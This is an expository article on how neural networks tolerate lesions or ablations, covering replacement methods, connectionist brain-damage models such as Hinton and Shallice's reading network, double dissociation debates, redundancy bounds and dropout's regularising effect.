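# Which architectural properties make neural networks fragile or robust to internal lesions

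## What is a lesion in a neural network, and how is tolerance to it measured?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training stores what the network learns in its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between units. A lesion is the deliberate removal or silencing of part of the network after training. The word comes from neurology, where doctors infer what a brain region does from which abilities patients lose when injury or disease destroys it. Machine-learning researchers usually call this ablation.

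Networks vary widely in how well they withstand lesions. Some perform almost as well without an entire layer, while others fail after losing a handful of units. This matters to engineers who want smaller models and to researchers who remove parts of a network to learn what they do. It may also matter for safety. Developers edit trained models to make them refuse harmful requests or forget harmful information, and later training can undo these edits. Whether networks that tolerate lesions also keep such edits is a separate question, and answering it requires a clear definition of tolerance.

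Lesion tolerance is how little a specified behaviour degrades when an experimenter removes a specified kind and amount of the network. These specifications are necessary because the same network can look robust or fragile depending on what is removed, what replaces it and what the test measures.

### What there is to remove

The smallest removable part is a single weight; setting it to zero cuts one connection. A unit, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one number, its activation. Setting the activation to zero cuts all the unit's outgoing connections. Most large language models are transformers, whose layers each contain an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which carries information from some positions in the text to others. The MLP block then processes each position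 separately. An experimenter can remove one head, one block or the whole layer.

At each position, a transformer layer takes in a list of numbers *h*, computes *f*(*h*) from it, and outputs the sum *h* + *f*(*h*). This running sum is called the residual stream, and every later component and the final prediction use it. Removing a layer means dropping *f*(*h*) and letting *h* pass through unchanged, which is how *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) treats the layers of a Qwen model. Single heads and blocks can be removed in a similar way. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gate that multiplies a component's contribution to the stream by zero, which leaves every weight in place and makes the lesion reversible.

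Networks also store information along directions that span many units, and an experimenter can remove one of these directions. If *w* is a vector of length one in that direction, the lesion subtracts the component of *h* along *w*, giving *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*. The direction usually comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations.

Deleting the one direction that a probe reads can remove much less information than it seems to, so a model that tolerates the lesion may still have the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example with two coordinates. Suppose a network writes the same yes-or-no fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. The lesion leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second coordinate without loss, and the network's own performance depends on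 which copy the later layers use. In every case that Jiang tested, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then deleted direction after direction until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 0.03 when the same number of random directions were deleted.

Pruning is a form of lesioning in which engineers remove the weights or units that contribute least, so that the model runs faster or uses less memory. They often retrain what remains. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units one at a time from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. The researchers shortlisted the second unit for pruning. Successful pruning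 is therefore evidence only about a network's least important parts, and the same network may depend heavily on others.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or handle legal text. It shifts many weights, mostly by small amounts, to improve performance on the new data, and removes no part of the network. A lesion is a large change to a few parts and serves no training objective, so a network could easily tolerate one kind of change and not the other.

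### Choices that decide the result

Later layers still need a value in place of the missing output. Researchers commonly use zero, the part's mean output over a sample of inputs, or its output on another input drawn at random, which they call resampling.

If a unit's activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and its outgoing weight is *w*, zeroing the unit lowers the input to the next layer by 5*w* on average. Replacing the activation with its mean leaves that average unchanged and removes only the variation around it. The typical (root-mean-square) disturbance is about 5.1*w* for zeroing, 1*w* for mean replacement and 1.4*w* for resampling, where both the true value and its substitute vary. All three replacements erase the same information about the network's input, but zeroing disturbs the next layer about five times as much as mean replacement because it also removes the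 constant 5 that the layer was trained with.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call these two effects deletion and spoofing. The lesion deletes information, and the replacement value can also feed false or incoherent information to later layers. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the replacement constant that does the least damage. On a name-completion task in GPT-2-small, an early language model, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zeroing for the median component and 33.0% as much as mean replacement, so most of the damage measured by these two usual methods came from the replacement value.

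However, setting components to zero can do less damage than replacing them with resampled values. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, which keeps only the components identified as responsible for a prediction and replaces everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeroing had also removed the components that worked against the prediction.

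A lesion can be random, or it can be targeted at the parts that seem to matter most. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared the two kinds in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, they found the units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences, zeroed them, and tested on new sentence pairs whether the model still gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

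Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. Targeted lesions also did more damage than random ones when they covered 0.5% or 5% of units, and when Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the units' activations with their means instead of zero. The effect of the targeted 1% lesion varied widely between models, lowering accuracy by 20.91% in one and 0.76% in another.

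Removing several parts of a network together often does more harm than the separate losses would suggest. Meyes and colleagues found this for pairs of units in their digit network. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found something similar at a much larger scale in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed weights in language models and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions to several layers at once produced symptoms, while lesions confined to one layer produced no detectable ones.

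The result also depends on whether the network is tested before or after retraining. In another experiment, Meyes and colleagues damaged VGG-19, an image classifier, and then retrained it. Most of the lost accuracy came back within one episode of training, even with up to 80% of the filters (the units of an image network) in one layer removed. A test after retraining measures how readily the remaining filters relearn the task. That is useful to know when pruning, but the network may have had no tolerance at the moment of the lesion.

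### Do different kinds of damage amount to the same thing?

Psychologists who used lesioned networks as models of brain damage mostly assumed that different kinds of damage affect a network's behaviour in the same way. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tested this assumption in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. They distinguished five kinds of damage: cutting connections, removing units, adding random noise to weights, adding noise to activations, and scaling all weights down by a common factor.

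Guest and colleagues first tested a network that learns the names and features of 48 objects and must name each from its visual features. They trained twenty copies on each of two sets of object descriptions and applied every kind of damage except activation noise. With the first set, cutting connections hurt the naming of animals and artefacts equally, while noise on the weights hurt animals more. With the second, which followed a published template for the same model, cutting connections hurt artefacts more. The sets looked much alike, but animals had about 42 features each in the first and about 36 in the second. When the researchers raised that number in the second set, the network behaved as it had with the first.

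The results differed in the other case, a recurrent network (one that feeds its own previous state back in at each step) that had learned to make coffee and tea as sequences of actions. Four of the five kinds of damage produced the same pattern of errors. The fifth, scaling the weights, had no effect until the factor fell below 0.88 for coffee or 0.49 for tea, and then the network left out whole subtasks. Both models are small, so these results don't establish which kinds of damage are interchangeable in a transformer. They do show that architecture alone doesn't determine a network's weak spot, which can change with the training data.

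### Was it the content or the jolt?

Even a well-chosen replacement disturbs the network, and some places may be sensitive to any disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) controls for this sensitivity in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running internal state. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a list of numbers to the residual stream, and the control adds the same numbers in shuffled order. The shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it is unrelated to what the block computed.

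On 50,000 images, real removal and the shuffled control did nearly the same damage. The most harmful removal of a block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and its shuffled control lowered it by 1.29. Averaged over the twelve blocks of the smallest model, the difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The test can detect differences in other models. In two attention-only classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, real removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the control did, respectively.

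If removing a block does more harm than the shuffled version, the harm can't be explained as what any disturbance of that size at that point would do. If the two do equal harm, the damage score isn't evidence that the network needed what the block computed. The control matches the size and place of the disturbance but not its direction, and a network may be more sensitive in some directions than in others. Removing a MambaVision block also does little damage, 0.34 points on average in the smallest model compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small, which leaves less room for a difference between removal and the control. And because MambaVision's Mamba blocks always precede its attention blocks within a stage, we can't tell from this model whether the attention positions are more fragile because of the kind of block or its depth.

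The content of the blocks did matter when they were removed together. Removing all six attention blocks caused a loss of 20.6 points, almost seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. Shuffled disturbances to the same six blocks, kept aligned with one another, caused a loss of 7.8 points.

### The damage curve

A damage curve plots performance against the fraction of the network removed. Guest and colleagues cut from 2.5% to 50% of connections in equal steps, while Roll and colleagues zeroed 25, 50, 75 and 100% of a weight matrix. Random lesions need to be repeated at each level because two lesions of equal size can damage different parts of the network. The surviving weights should also stay unchanged. Dropout, a training method that silences random units, normally scales up the remaining units to keep the total signal constant. Roll and colleagues left this step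 out because it would change the damage they wanted to measure.

As more of a network is lesioned, its performance may decline gradually or stay nearly flat and then drop sharply. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that in two models that describe images, language first deteriorated and then broke down completely past a threshold. A targeted lesion can cause a collapse very early, as when Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, disabled a 72-billion-parameter model by silencing three neurons.

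Performance averaged over many networks can decline smoothly even if each network collapses abruptly, because the collapses happen at different points. The shape of the curve also depends on how performance is measured. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, whereas perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rises whenever the model gives the correct text a lower probability, and has no upper limit. The two kinds of measure can even move in opposite directions. Kousar and Zia found a block whose removal lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct answer.

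### Three reasons why a lesion may do little

A network may tolerate losing a part because nothing downstream depends on it. Another part may also do the same job, but this duplication protects the network only when one copy is enough. If later layers need the sum of two copies, losing one halves the signal. Finally, something downstream may offset the loss by changing what it does once the part is gone, which researchers call self-repair.

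The three look identical on the damage curve for a single part. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this difficulty exists in principle as well as in practice. They constructed a case in which two parts have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and no effect when removed alone, yet one becomes essential once a third part is removed and the other never does.

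Removing several parts together can distinguish backup parts from unused ones. In GPT-2-small, three attention heads supply the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so the backups were certainly being used. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general test by measuring the effect of removing each part both with the main heads present and with them absent, and looking for parts whose effect is larger when the main heads are absent.

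It takes a further test to distinguish a duplicate, which carries on exactly as before, from an offset, which requires some other part to change its output. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the heads identified by their earlier test at their outputs from the intact model. The preference for the right name fell sharply, which means that much of the protection came from those heads changing their outputs after the lesion.

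## What did the connectionist lesion studies of the 1980s and 1990s find?

Connectionism, a movement that flourished in psychology and AI research in the 1980s, tried to explain mental abilities with networks of simple units. Connectionists expected these networks to withstand lesions because they used distributed representations, which spread each item over many units and use each unit for many items. Losing a unit dedicated to one word would erase that word, but if all the words share all the units, the loss weakens each word only a little and the network can still produce the correct answer. Performance should therefore fall gradually as the lesion grows, which connectionists called graceful degradation. This property also made networks attractive as models of brain damage. As Plaut and Shallice (1993) pointed out in *Deep Dyslexia*, a network that degrades gradually passes through many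 states between perfect performance and total failure, so researchers can compare its errors in detail with those of patients.

In an early lesion study from 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to turn 20 three-letter words into patterns of meaning through 20 intermediate units. When they removed single intermediate units, only 1.4% of the answers were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 59% were the exact meaning of another word, and these words resembled the correct one in spelling or meaning more than chance would predict.

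### A network that misreads words

Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. Patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Most earlier explanations required a separate injury for each kind of error. In *Lesioning an Attractor Network* (1991), Hinton and Tim Shallice produced both kinds with a single lesion to a neural network. Guest and colleagues count this among the earliest uses of the technique.

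The network learned to turn the spellings of 40 short words into their meanings, which Hinton and Shallice hand-coded as combinations of 68 features such as "has legs" and "found on farms". Activity passed from 28 letter units through 40 intermediate units to 68 meaning units. The meaning units also exchanged activity with 60 "clean-up" units. Hinton and Shallice included only a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, which kept the total to about 3,300.

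Because of this loop, the network produced a meaning over several steps. The direct pathway from the letters supplied a rough first version, which the clean-up units then corrected until it stopped changing. A stable pattern that activity settles into this way is called an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it form its basin of attraction. Training gave each of the 40 meanings its own attractor. This made the task easier, because networks have trouble turning similar inputs such as "cat" and "cot" into very different outputs. With wide basins, the first versions of the two meanings can be quite similar, as long as each falls in the right basin.

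Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added random noise to the weights, varying the location and severity of the damage. They compared each output with the 40 meanings using the cosine, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. They counted an output as a response if its cosine with the nearest word was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than with any other word. Otherwise they recorded an omission.

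Damage almost anywhere produced visual errors ("cat" read as "cot"), semantic errors ("cat" as "dog") and mixed errors ("cat" as "rat"), all more often than random responding would. The one exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which the network tolerated best. Lesions near the letters led to relatively more visual errors and lesions near the meanings to more semantic ones, but the kind of error is a poor guide to where the damage is, because even damage confined to the clean-up loop caused visual errors. According to Plaut and Shallice, this happens because a lesion shifts the boundaries of the basins, so that the normal first version of "cat" may now fall in the basin of "cot".

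The location of a lesion greatly affected how much damage the network could take. Removing 30% of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units, about 84 connections, left 35.3% of responses correct. Removing every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, about 1,020, left 40% correct. The lesion to the clean-up connections also spared more information. In 91.7% of the omissions after it, the output was still closest to the right category of meaning, compared with 48.3% after the lesion to the letter connections and 20% expected from guessing.

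Lesion results from a single trained network may not generalize. After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of food words correctly, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. A second copy of the network, trained from different random starting weights, showed no such advantage for food words.

### Which properties produced the errors?

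Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the model in several ways to find out which of its features mattered. They concluded that four features produced the resemblance to deep dyslexia: distributed representations of both spelling and meaning; learning by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error; attractors for word meanings; and richer representations for concrete words than for abstract ones.

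The details of the wiring mattered surprisingly little. Networks with different architectures made the same mix of errors, provided that attractors still operated downstream of the lesion. They also did so when trained with a different learning procedure, and when a second network that generated pronunciations replaced the cosine test. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that an undamaged network of this type makes the same mix of errors when its input is degraded, as do ordinary readers trying to recognise degraded words. The errors thus seem to come from the layout of the attractors, which either a lesion or degraded input can expose.

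The first three properties explain what kinds of error a damaged network makes, and the fourth also helps to explain which words it loses. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more active features than abstract ones. Because abstract words had fewer features, they engaged the clean-up units less effectively and depended more on the direct pathway. Lesions to the direct pathway therefore impaired performance more on abstract words, while severe lesions to the clean-up pathway impaired it more on concrete words.

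### The dispute over double dissociation

This pair of opposite results is a double dissociation, in which damage at one place harms ability A more than B, and damage at another harms B more than A. Neuropsychologists had long taken double dissociations in patients as evidence that the brain handles the two abilities in separate modules. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while another, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. David Plaut argued in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995) that this inference fails, because his reading network showed the same reversal and had no module for either kind of word.

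In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) studied the question in a much simpler network of 8 input units, 16 hidden units (units between input and output) and 8 output units. It learned to copy strings of eight binary digits, except that for 32 of the 256 strings it had to flip the last three digits. Removing one hidden unit caused errors on 0.9% of the regular strings and 50% of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50% of the regular strings and 25% of the exceptions. The contrast was even clearer for two single connections. Removing one caused errors on 0.4% of the regular strings and 50% of the exceptions, while removing the other caused errors on 41.5% of the regular strings and none of the exceptions.

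Bullinaria and Chater doubted that these results would hold in larger networks. Their own network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, yet some individual units and connections still had a large effect without performing any function the researchers could identify. The statistical test also produced too many false positives. With random weights, 2,491 of 10,000 trials showed a difference between regular strings and exceptions, when only 1,000 should have done so by chance. On a different task, such differences were rarer than chance would predict.

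Their later work with larger networks confirmed the doubt. Bullinaria (2005) recounts in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the double dissociations became single ones once the networks had many more hidden units than they needed, with regular items always outlasting irregular ones. Regular items last longer because they call for similar changes to the weights, so training on one helps the others, whereas the changes that irregular items require partly cancel out. By the end of training, the outputs for regular items therefore lie further on the correct side of the threshold between a right and a wrong answer. Damage moves all outputs towards the threshold or scatters them at random, so the items closest to it tend to fail first. Frequent items have the same advantage over rare ones, because training strengthens them more often. Bullinaria found that a network with 100 hidden units lost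 items in roughly the reverse of the order in which it had learned them.

Bullinaria attributes Plaut's double dissociation to lesions in two places with different functions. Removing connections between the letter units and the hidden layer mostly impaired performance on abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired performance on concrete words, because the two kinds of word depend on these pathways to different degrees. Lesions in either place alone produce a single dissociation, as Bullinaria's account predicts. He thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether to call the two places modules, and he would rather avoid the word. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, which is small by Bullinaria's standards. But his explanation relies on how much performance on each kind of word depends on a pathway, rather than on a few unusually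 important units, so it could also hold in a larger network.

Bullinaria's rule that large networks without modules show only single dissociations holds only if the experimenter controls for frequency and similar factors. The exception arises when frequency favors one kind of item and regularity favors the other. Virginia Marchman had reported in 1993 that irregular past tenses survived damage better than regular ones, apparently the reverse of Bullinaria's result, but she had trained her network on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Bullinaria reproduced the reversal by presenting some irregular items 20 times as often as some regular ones. In a shorter paper, *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, he shows that the frequent irregular items do better after light damage and the rare regular items do better after heavy damage, so their damage curves cross. Neuropsychologists already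 discount such crossings, since two tasks that draw on one resource in different ways can produce them. But in the 2005 chapter, Bullinaria accepts that damage throughout a fully distributed network can also produce a strong double dissociation between these two kinds of item.

### Why damage to both halves is worse

The effect of a lesion also depends on the spatial pattern of the damage, even when the total amount stays the same. Surgeons have known since the 1950s that removing the hippocampus on both sides of the brain devastates memory, while removing it on one side does much less harm. *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, 2013) found the same difference in networks where the obvious explanation, that each side holds a spare copy of the other's information, doesn't apply.

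Schapiro and colleagues' main network learned the names, appearance and other properties of 48 objects, using 64 hidden units in two halves. Each half had 90% of the possible connections among its own units, but only 10% of those to the other half. They removed connections either from both halves or, at twice the rate, from one half only, so that the total damage was about equal. They then tested the network on naming pictures and matching words to pictures. Spreading the damage over both halves did far more harm, and the gap widened as the lesions grew. Even the complete loss of one half had a fairly small effect, especially if the network had some retraining.

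The mechanism is easiest to follow in a simpler version, in which activity passes once from input to output. To match a word to a picture, the network's response to the name must resemble its response to the picture. Suppose that before the lesion the two produce identical input to the hidden units, so their cosine is 1. Let *L* and *R* be the fractions of incoming connections that survive on the left and on the right. Damage has two effects on each half. It distorts the patterns, which lowers the cosine within that half to *L* or *R*. It also weakens them, which reduces the half's influence on the overall comparison in the same proportion. The overall cosine is then

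(*L*² + *R*²) / (*L* + *R*).

Removing half of the connections on one side gives an overall cosine of 0.83, while removing a quarter on each side gives 0.75. The difference is much larger when the damage is doubled. Removing all the connections on one side returns the cosine to 1, because that half no longer contributes anything, while removing half on each side lowers it to 0.5. The simulations followed these curves closely. A moderately damaged half can therefore distort the overall pattern more than a silent one. This resembles Li and Janson's distinction between deleting information and feeding false values to later layers, since a partly damaged half does both.

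Schapiro and colleagues also tested the idea of spare copies directly. They left units out of the comparison without damaging the rest of the network, taking them either all from one half or equally from both. The choice made no reliable difference, so the halves were no more redundant with each other than the units within each half were. In the simple network, the advantage of one-sided damage came from losing connections, which leaves units in place with weaker and distorted input. Removing whole units from one half had an advantage in a recurrent network, where surviving units pass distorted activity to one another, mostly within the same half. They showed this with 400 hidden units, because in smaller networks losing a single unit can have large effects specific to that network.

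### Retraining on some items restores others

A damaged network can recover material that its retraining leaves out. Hinton and Sejnowski first described this in 1986, and Hinton and Plaut (1987) analysed it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. Hinton and Plaut taught a network with 100 hidden units to associate 100 random inputs with 100 random outputs. Then they taught it five new associations, which interfered with the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in retraining, the associations they left out improved almost as much as those they retrained, even when they retrained just ten.

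The pairs had nothing in common except the weights that stored them, so similarity between them can't explain the effect. Learning the new associations had moved these weights away from values that suited all 100 old ones, and correcting the errors on some of the old ones moved the weights part of the way back.

Hinton and Plaut calculated how much retraining some associations improves others in a network without hidden units, whose inputs are random zeros and ones and whose weights have been disturbed by random noise. At the start, retraining one association improves another by a quarter as much, on average, as retraining the second directly would. If 50 associations are retrained, each improves by one full step from its own retraining plus 49 quarter-steps from the others, or 13.25 steps. An association outside the set gets 50 quarter-steps, or 12.5 steps, which is 94% as much. With ten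 retrained associations, the figure is 77%. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues, and it depends on how much the inputs overlap. Inputs whose values average zero overlap much less in large networks, so retraining one association does little for another, although a larger network can also store more associations to retrain.

The disturbance in that experiment was new learning, which is closer to fine-tuning than to a lesion. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, repeated the test after real lesions, using a version of Hinton and Shallice's reading network. He removed enough connections to lower its accuracy to about 20%, then retrained it on half of the words. Accuracy on the other half rose from 20% to 68% when the lesion was in the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units. When it was in the connections from the letters to the intermediate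 units, the retrained words recovered more slowly and the others didn't improve.

Plaut traced the difference to what each set of connections does. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so relearning it for some words helps with the rest. The first connections have to turn similar spellings into unrelated meanings, so what they relearn for one word does not help with another. Connections between these two places gave an intermediate result, with the untrained words gaining 24% as much as the retrained ones. Retraining on words that were unusual for their category also restored more of the other words than retraining on typical ones did.

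Because networks can recover in this way, a sharp drop in performance after a lesion doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost the information. Recovery also complicates comparisons between networks. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining could create, remove or reverse a dissociation in networks with barely enough units for their task. In networks with units to spare, retraining fully compensated for the damage and left no dissociation.

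### From forty words to large models

Some of these findings depend on features that large language models lack. The reading network settled on a meaning by passing activity around a loop, and Plaut and Shallice note that a network whose units update only once can't form attractors. A transformer processes each position in a single pass through its layers. Its later layers may still correct the output of earlier ones, but they would have to do so without attractors.

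Network size can make lesion results misleading. Small networks can show double dissociations merely because a few units matter too much, and random lesions in large networks can miss real specialisation. Bullinaria and Chater imagined a network with two modules of 100 units each among 200 other units. A large random lesion would almost never hit one module and spare the other, and there are too many combinations of units to test them all. Researchers now avoid this problem by choosing which units to lesion based on their activity, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did for grammatical constructions.

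Bullinaria also thought that a network with enough units spreads its processing over many of them more or less automatically. Qin and colleagues disabled a 72-billion-parameter model by silencing three neurons, which is strong evidence against relying on this. A network can degrade gracefully under random lesions, which usually spare most of the important units, and still be extremely fragile under targeted ones.

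The results most likely to carry over to language models are those that depend on learning by gradient descent, which both kinds of network use. For example, if Bullinaria's account holds for language models, a model under increasing random damage should lose rare and irregular facts before common and regular ones. Following the relearning experiments, researchers could also retrain the damaged model on some of the facts it has lost and check whether it recovers the others.

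## Do spare units protect a network, and does dropout make it use them?

Bullinaria expected a network with plenty of units to spread its processing over many of them. Suppose it does so perfectly, with *n* units each supplying an equal share of a signal. Losing *k* of them leaves 1 − *k*/*n* of the signal. If a later unit needs at least half of the signal to respond correctly, a network with 100 such units can lose any 50 of them and still give the right answer. But a network of the same size in which one unit supplies the whole signal fails if it loses that unit.

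Averaging over random lesions can hide this difference. If an experimenter removes each unit with a probability of 10%, both networks keep 90% of the signal on average. The first network usually keeps between 84% and 96%, while the second keeps all of it nine times out of ten and none of it otherwise. A targeted lesion reveals the difference, because only the second network has a single unit whose removal eliminates the signal.

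### Does tolerance come free with size?

Engineers hoping to run neural networks on unreliable hardware have disagreed about which of these arrangements training tends to produce. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) reviews the dispute. Among the optimists, Tai showed that a Hopfield network, which stores patterns as attractors, can tolerate losses of up to 40%, and Belfore and Johnson concluded that the non-critical components of a neural computer need not be especially reliable.

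Carter and Segee reported that networks do not always tolerate the loss of units, and Segee found that tolerance depended on the training algorithm and the starting weights. Nijhuis concluded that designers have to use a suitable training scheme to make networks tolerant. Von Seelen and Mallot questioned whether networks have spare capacity, since a network may use all its resources to balance accuracy against speed. Carter and Segee also found that pruning usually did little to reduce tolerance. If the pruned units had been sharing the work, removing them should have made the networks more fragile, so they probably contributed little.

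Designers can also add redundancy by hand. One published procedure replaces each hidden unit with *r* copies that have the same incoming weights as the original and its outgoing weights divided by *r*. The network computes exactly what it did before, but losing one copy removes only 1/*r* of the original unit's contribution. Chiu and colleagues combined this with pruning, removing the least relevant units and duplicating the most relevant ones.

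El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, argue that a network should not be expected to tolerate failures unless someone designed it to. If it can lose some neurons without any effect, the designer could have left them out. Tolerance therefore depends on over-provisioning, or having more neurons than the task requires, and nobody knows the minimum for a real task. Testing every possible lesion is impractical, because a chip with 150 neurons that might lose 50 has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of losses, each of which would need testing on every input.

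### A bound on the damage

El Mhamdi and colleagues instead derived a limit on the damage that anyone can compute from the network's weights and layout. It applies to plain networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Suppose that *f* units in one layer fail and output zero, and that *m* more hidden layers lie between them and the output. The failures then change the output by at most

*C* × *f* × (*K* *N*₁ *w*₁) × (*K* *N*₂ *w*₂) × … × (*K* *N*ₘ *w*ₘ) × *v*.

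*C* is the largest output that a unit in the damaged layer can produce. *N*₁ is the number of working units in the next layer, and *w*₁ is the size of the largest weight leading into that layer; the other *N*s and *w*s are the same quantities for later layers. *v* is the largest weight leading to the output, and *K* is the steepest slope of the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its activation. If several layers have failures, the limit is the sum of one such term for each damaged layer. El Mhamdi and colleagues also prove a version for random failures, which uses mean absolute weights instead of the largest ones and limits the expected error.

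With a single hidden layer, the limit is *C* × *f* × *v*. If the intact network is accurate to within *ε*′ and the task allows an error of *ε*, the network tolerates (*ε* − *ε*′)/(*Cv*) failures. Spreading a total outgoing weight *W* evenly over *n* units makes each weight *W*/*n*, so the network tolerates *n*(*ε* − *ε*′)/(*CW*) failures. Copying every unit while keeping *W* fixed therefore doubles the number of tolerable failures, but the tolerable fraction stays the same. If one unit has all the weight, the mean weight is still *W*/*n* and the limit on the expected error does not change, but the worst-case limit is *n* times as large.

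Steep activation functions amplify failures because the error passes through one in every later layer. If *K* is the function's steepest slope, a disturbance of size *d* in a unit's input changes its activation by up to *Kd*. After three layers the factor is *K*³, or 8 if *K* is 2 and 1/8 if *K* is 0.5. An early failure can do more harm than a late one when *K* is above 1, and less when *K* is below 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues observed this reversal in small random networks. In four-layer networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and *K* times the input for positive ones, the error grew as *K*⁴. With S-shaped activation functions, whose output can't exceed a fixed maximum, the error levelled off as *K* increased.

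With rectified linear units, part of the growth in error is a change of scale. If the units have no constant offsets and the weights stay fixed, the intact network's output also grows as *K*⁴, so the error is no larger in proportion to the signal. Halving *K* also gains nothing if the weights double during training.

Flatter functions also make learning harder. During training, corrections are multiplied by the functions' slopes as they pass back through the network, so they shrink when *K* is small. When El Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, those with *K* close to zero had not converged after more than 1,000 passes through the data, and those with *K* above 1 also failed to converge. Learning was most efficient in between, so lowering *K* to gain robustness can make learning less efficient.

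### How dropout rewards sharing

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, mainly to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. For each training example, the algorithm switches off each unit with probability *p* and multiplies the activations of the remaining units by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the expected total the same. It then computes the output and the error, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and restores all the units before choosing a new random set to switch off for the next example. After training, every unit stays on and the rescaling stops.

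For a single linear unit, a short calculation shows what this procedure rewards. The unit has inputs *x*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢ, and its output Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ should match a target *y*. Dropout multiplies each input by a random number *m*ᵢ, which is 0 with probability *p* and 1/(1 − *p*) otherwise. The mean of *m*ᵢ is 1, and its variance is

(1 − *p*) × 1/(1 − *p*)² − 1 = *p*/(1 − *p*).

The random numbers are independent, so the variances of the separate terms add up. The output keeps its mean of Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and acquires a variance of *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σ*w*ᵢ²*x*ᵢ². The expected squared error equals the squared error of the mean output plus this variance:

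(*y* − Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)² + *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σ*w*ᵢ²*x*ᵢ².

Averaging over the training examples replaces each *x*ᵢ² with its mean. Dropout therefore adds a penalty of *p*/(1 − *p*) times the sum, over all weights, of the squared weight times its mean squared input. Hastie derives the same result for linear regression in *Ridge Regularization* (2020), and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) gives an approximate version for a wider class of single-layer models.

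If *n* inputs always have the same value, the unit's output depends only on their total weight *W*, and the penalty is smallest when each input gets *W*/*n*. The sum of squared weights is then *n* × (*W*/*n*)² = *W*²/*n*, compared with *W*² when a single input has all the weight. Dividing the weight equally among ten such inputs therefore cuts the penalty by 90%. In effect, dropout penalises the variation between random lesions that distinguished the two networks of 100 units.

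Spare units also reduce how much the penalty shrinks the intact unit's output. If all the inputs carry the same value and the target is that value, the best total weight under dropout is 1/(1 + *p*/((1 − *p*)*n*)), where *p* is the dropout rate and *n* is the number of inputs. At a dropout rate of 50%, the best total weight is 0.5 with one input, so the intact unit reproduces only half of the signal. With ten inputs, it is 0.91.

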